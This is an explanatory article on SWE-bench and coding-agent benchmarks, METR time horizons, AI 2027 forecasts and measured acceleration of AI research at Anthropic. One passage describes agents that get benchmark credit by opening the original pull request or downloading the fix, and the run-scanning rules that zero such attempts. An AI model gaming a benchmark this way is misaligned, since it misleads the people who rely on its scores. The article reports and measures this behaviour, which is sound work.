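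Some launches cite a combined score instead. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, it quoted the Coding Agent Index, according to LLM Reference's *AA Coding Agent Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records how often the software engineering part of that index has changed:

| Index version | In use from | Software engineering test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2026 | Hard subset of SWE-bench Pro |
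| 1.1 | June 2026 | DeepSWE |
| 2.0 | October 2026 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
| 2.1 | November 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0 |

The other two parts are still Terminal-Bench and Scale's questions about large codebases, though Artificial Analysis has updated both.

The index now has stricter rules against copying. Agents working on FrontierCode tasks may use the internet, but software scans the record of each run and gives a zero if the agent opened the original pull request or downloaded the fix. In less clear cases, such as when an agent downloads files from a copy of the repository, a model reviews the evidence. Artificial Analysis publishes the share of attempts that passed but lost their score under these rules. On Terminal-Bench, an agent that searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task itself keeps its score.

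These frequent changes make it harder to follow progress over time. The score OpenAI quoted for GPT-5.6 in July came from version 1.1, so it can't be compared with a version 2.1 score from November unless someone runs both models on the same version.

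## The benchmark in forecasts of automated AI research

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company automates coding, then AI research, and by the end of 2027 has built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. One of its checkable predictions was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025.

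*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, reports that the best score was 74.5 percent, from Claude Opus 4.1. This was a gain of only 2.5 points, compared with the expected 13.

How far the forecast fell short depends on which scores count. If Claude Sonnet 4's 80.2 percent with a selector counts, scores had risen by about 8 of the predicted 13 points. *Checking in on AI-2027* gives a more favorable assessment, finding that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 came true in September. That may be fair for OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, but the best score on Verified was only about 81 percent at the end of the year.

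### Other forecasts of the score

In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
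|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug repair | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. The forecasters had sensible reasons for optimism. Some expected the new reasoning models to be especially good at its tasks, some pointed out that companies were optimising their models for it, and others noted that scores tend to climb quickly once a benchmark is half solved.

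Epoch AI found the shortfall slightly puzzling. In its own runs, 87 percent of the tasks had been solved by at least one model, and it estimated that too few tasks were faulty to explain why scores stopped at 81 percent.

Prediction markets did better on 2025. In October of that year, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* gave a 59 percent chance to the range from 75 to 85 percent, where the result fell, and 36 percent to anything higher. In December 2025, Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* put the chance of reaching that score by the end of 2026 at only 45 percent. By May 2026, the chance it gave to 2026 alone had risen to 82 percent, and Kadam reports a score of 97 percent for September. Few people traded in this market, so its prices are weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed.

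The score rose more slowly than many people expected in 2025 and faster than the market forecast in 2026. Contamination may explain part of the later rise. Forecasters have to predict how companies will train for the test and run it, as well as how capable their models will be.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Scores on SWE-bench Verified cannot exceed 100 percent, so forecasters cannot extrapolate them to the much harder work of an AI researcher. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes this as a general problem, because models master each benchmark within a few years and scores on its replacement aren't comparable. METR's time horizon avoids the problem because task length has no upper limit.

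Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, which ranged from picking out a file by its name to an eight-hour job speeding up a trading program, and beyond. Skilled people attempted most of them. For each task, the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful people's times, an average that suits numbers differing by large factors. They ran each agent about eight times per task and fitted this curve to the results:

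p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is its 50 percent time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose that an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs on 15-minute tasks, 5 of 10 on one-hour tasks and 2 of 10 on four-hour tasks. The best fit is h = 60 minutes and β = 1, which reduces the formula to

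p = 1 / (1 + t/60)

and gives exactly 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The agent has a 50 percent horizon of an hour but an 80 percent horizon of only 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar difference in real models, whose 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter.

A model can usually either do a task or not, so a horizon of an hour does not mean that the agent has an even chance on every one-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's later data on 228 tasks and 26 models. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, all its runs ended the same way 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if the runs were independent.

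Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, reaching about 110 minutes with o3. A working month is 167 hours, or 91 times as long, so reaching it would take about 6.5 more doublings. At seven months each, that is nearly four years. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon is mid-2029, but it could come in 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continues.

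An error in the time horizon shifts the forecast less than an error in its growth rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) calculates that if every measurement were wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast date would move by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months per doubling.

### The method applied to Verified

To check their trend on another benchmark, Kwa and colleagues used published SWE-bench Verified results for six models. They had no measured times for most tasks, so they used the time ranges that OpenAI's developers had estimated and assigned each range a single length: 3.9 minutes for "under 15 minutes", and 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours for the three longer ranges.

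| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

Time horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's tasks for models of the same period. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew 43-fold on Verified and less than fivefold on METR's tasks. Most of this difference comes from the weaker models. GPT-4's horizon on Verified is a seventh of its horizon on METR's tasks, while o1's two horizons are fairly close.

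Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates for the easiest tasks were too low. They had engineers complete four of these tasks, which took 33 minutes on average (again a geometric mean), over eight times the 3.9 minutes assumed. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, as expected. A weak model solves mostly easy tasks, so estimates that are too low for those tasks reduce its measured horizon more than a strong model's. Progress from one to the other then looks faster than it was.

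This explanation is plausible, but it is based on six tasks, and METR's engineers may have known the code less well than the engineers OpenAI's developers had in mind. If these tasks are typical, engineers like METR's take about as long on the "under 15 minutes" group as METR assumed for the next longer group, and the labels hardly rank the tasks by length.

Time horizons calculated from SWE-bench Verified also count a passing patch as a finished job, but METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of these patches.

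### Why recent horizons are uncertain

In 2026, METR's own tasks proved too easy to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about three for GPT-5, which was released six months earlier. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. To find where a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest.

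A model's time horizon also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, then a record. Its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's chart mean equal progress. To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relation from the data instead, they found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and then rose steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially.

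If the same is true of bug repairs, it is a serious problem for time horizons estimated from SWE-bench Verified, because most of its tasks are short and many fall in the range where length predicts difficulty least well. METR's longest tasks were about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relation between length and difficulty stays the same for longer tasks.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November, and its full title includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

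### The argument from coding to research

The forecast behind *AI 2027* treats a high coding score as only a step toward automated research. It first estimates when AI will saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning engineering problems. It then adds time to close the gaps between those problems and work at an AI company, where projects last longer, codebases are larger, feedback is poorer and several projects depend on one another. An AI that has closed these gaps is a "superhuman coder", which arrives in March 2027 in the scenario. Such coders would do the engineering for experiments so quickly that research would speed up and produce better AI, which would speed up research further.

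The newer AI Futures Project model relies heavily on time horizons. The group found that the 80 percent horizon had kept pace with a central version of its original forecast through 2025. In that version, the 80 percent horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Getting there from Opus 4.5's 27 minutes would take about eight doublings in 13 months, so growth would have to become much faster than METR had measured.

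Across all its quantitative predictions, including revenue and computing power, the group judged progress to be about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes a year in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff shifted that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

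Better forecasts of benchmark scores would not settle whether dates like these are right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the scores about as well as people who expected such machines later. Epoch AI explains that two forecasters can agree on future scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland expects transformative AI within years, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, has argued that it will take several decades, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to the ability that matters than Lifland does.

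### Objections and replies

Benchmark tasks have clear goals and automatic grading, which is one reason for doubts like Erdil's. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as mistakes that can't be undone or answers that can't be checked. Each additional sign lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" reports that between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. But the average task had only 3.2 of the 16 signs of messiness and none had more than 8, while the researchers thought writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Their data therefore can't show whether the trend holds for research.

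Missing context is another difficulty. When METR tested agents on a few of its own internal pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict. A ten-hour horizon measured on newcomers could therefore mean work that an experienced employee finishes in half an hour to two hours. Kwa and colleagues answer that new employees begin to be useful after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might acquire the context for itself.

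A LessWrong reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* questioned the leap from coding tasks to software engineering and asked what score would mean that AI could take over the whole job. No score on SWE-bench Verified would show this, because a software project is more than a series of separate repairs. Longer tasks partly address this objection, but someone still has to choose the project.

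METR's November tests provide the best evidence that this choice is a separate skill. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, as its own researchers do, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they kept improving exponentially on tasks that software can check. Companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding success automatically, which is much harder when a good result takes months to recognise.

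Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that work inside AI companies already contradicts the forecasts. In OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI, he finds agents completing far shorter tasks than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. On OpenAI's internal work, the time horizon at an 80 percent success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* implies. These data are more relevant to AI research than any benchmark, though they depend on which jobs employees chose to give the agents. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, where there is now evidence of a large acceleration.

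### Tests closer to research

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 means matching human experts. The best AI score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, which Gemini 3 Pro achieved on the five of seven problems it attempted. Epoch AI warns that this doesn't show AI can automate research, because the problems have quick feedback and involve little parallel work, while real projects can have millions of lines of code. In terms of the *AI 2027* forecast, models are much closer to the starting point, but the gaps between the benchmark and real research remain.

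The MLE-bench and PaperBench results for OpenAI's o-series models date from early 2025 and add little about the models of late 2026.

A harder test is to improve something that experts have already improved many times. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and between May 2024 and early 2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to reduce it further, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

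METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 percent. It also calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve equal gains. The AI is the cheaper choice only below that budget. The six horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which is about three days of an expert's time. The project's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

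*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on work still closer to full research. The agents did the engineering for two research projects, but the original authors rejected the resulting papers. Although two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, they are direct examples of agents doing the engineering without producing acceptable research.

More systems are now said to do research on their own, and outsiders often can't check the claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems. Twenty came with public code, but only nine came with the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

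### Measured acceleration inside Anthropic

Forecasters also watch how much AI is already speeding up work at AI companies. On 5 November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

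METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of it to AI but called that share very uncertain. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

Earlier estimates were lower. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's August public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The new figure is higher partly because METR could include unreleased models.

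Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates. In informal polls, they said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. An earlier METR experiment gives reason for caution, because open-source developers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

Even if the polls were accurate, a company would not move 12 times as fast. Suppose that half of a project's time goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster and half on waiting for experiments to run. The project as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

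1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

This is the main reason the AI Futures Project expects gains in coding to exceed gains in research. Anthropic's staff had earlier reported a median twofold speed-up in coding, which the group took to imply a much smaller speed-up in research as a whole.

METR's result is surprisingly close to a prediction in *AI 2027* that AI would make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's figure is also 1.9, but it includes speedup from causes other than AI. If 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7. The comparison is rough, but *AI 2027* was much closer on research speed than on the Verified score, which suggests that the score was a poor indicator of how fast research was accelerating.

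Zvi reads the report as putting progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, with full self-improvement possibly less than a year away if the trend continues. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident in that conclusion. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the pace could increase, but noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

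Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Infobae also reports two reasons METR gave why the acceleration might be smaller than it looks. Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and the index used to measure research speed covers tasks that are easy to verify. Critics have long raised the second objection against SWE-bench too.

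### What forecasters rely on in late 2026

SWE-bench Verified no longer plays much of a part in these forecasts. For 2026, the AI Futures Project planned to follow studies of research speed-up, company revenues, coding time horizons and harder benchmarks. METR calculates its time horizons from its own tasks. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but a bug-repair score could not confirm that it had reached that goal. The Manifold market on reaching 95 percent still depends on Verified, but it predicts only the benchmark score.
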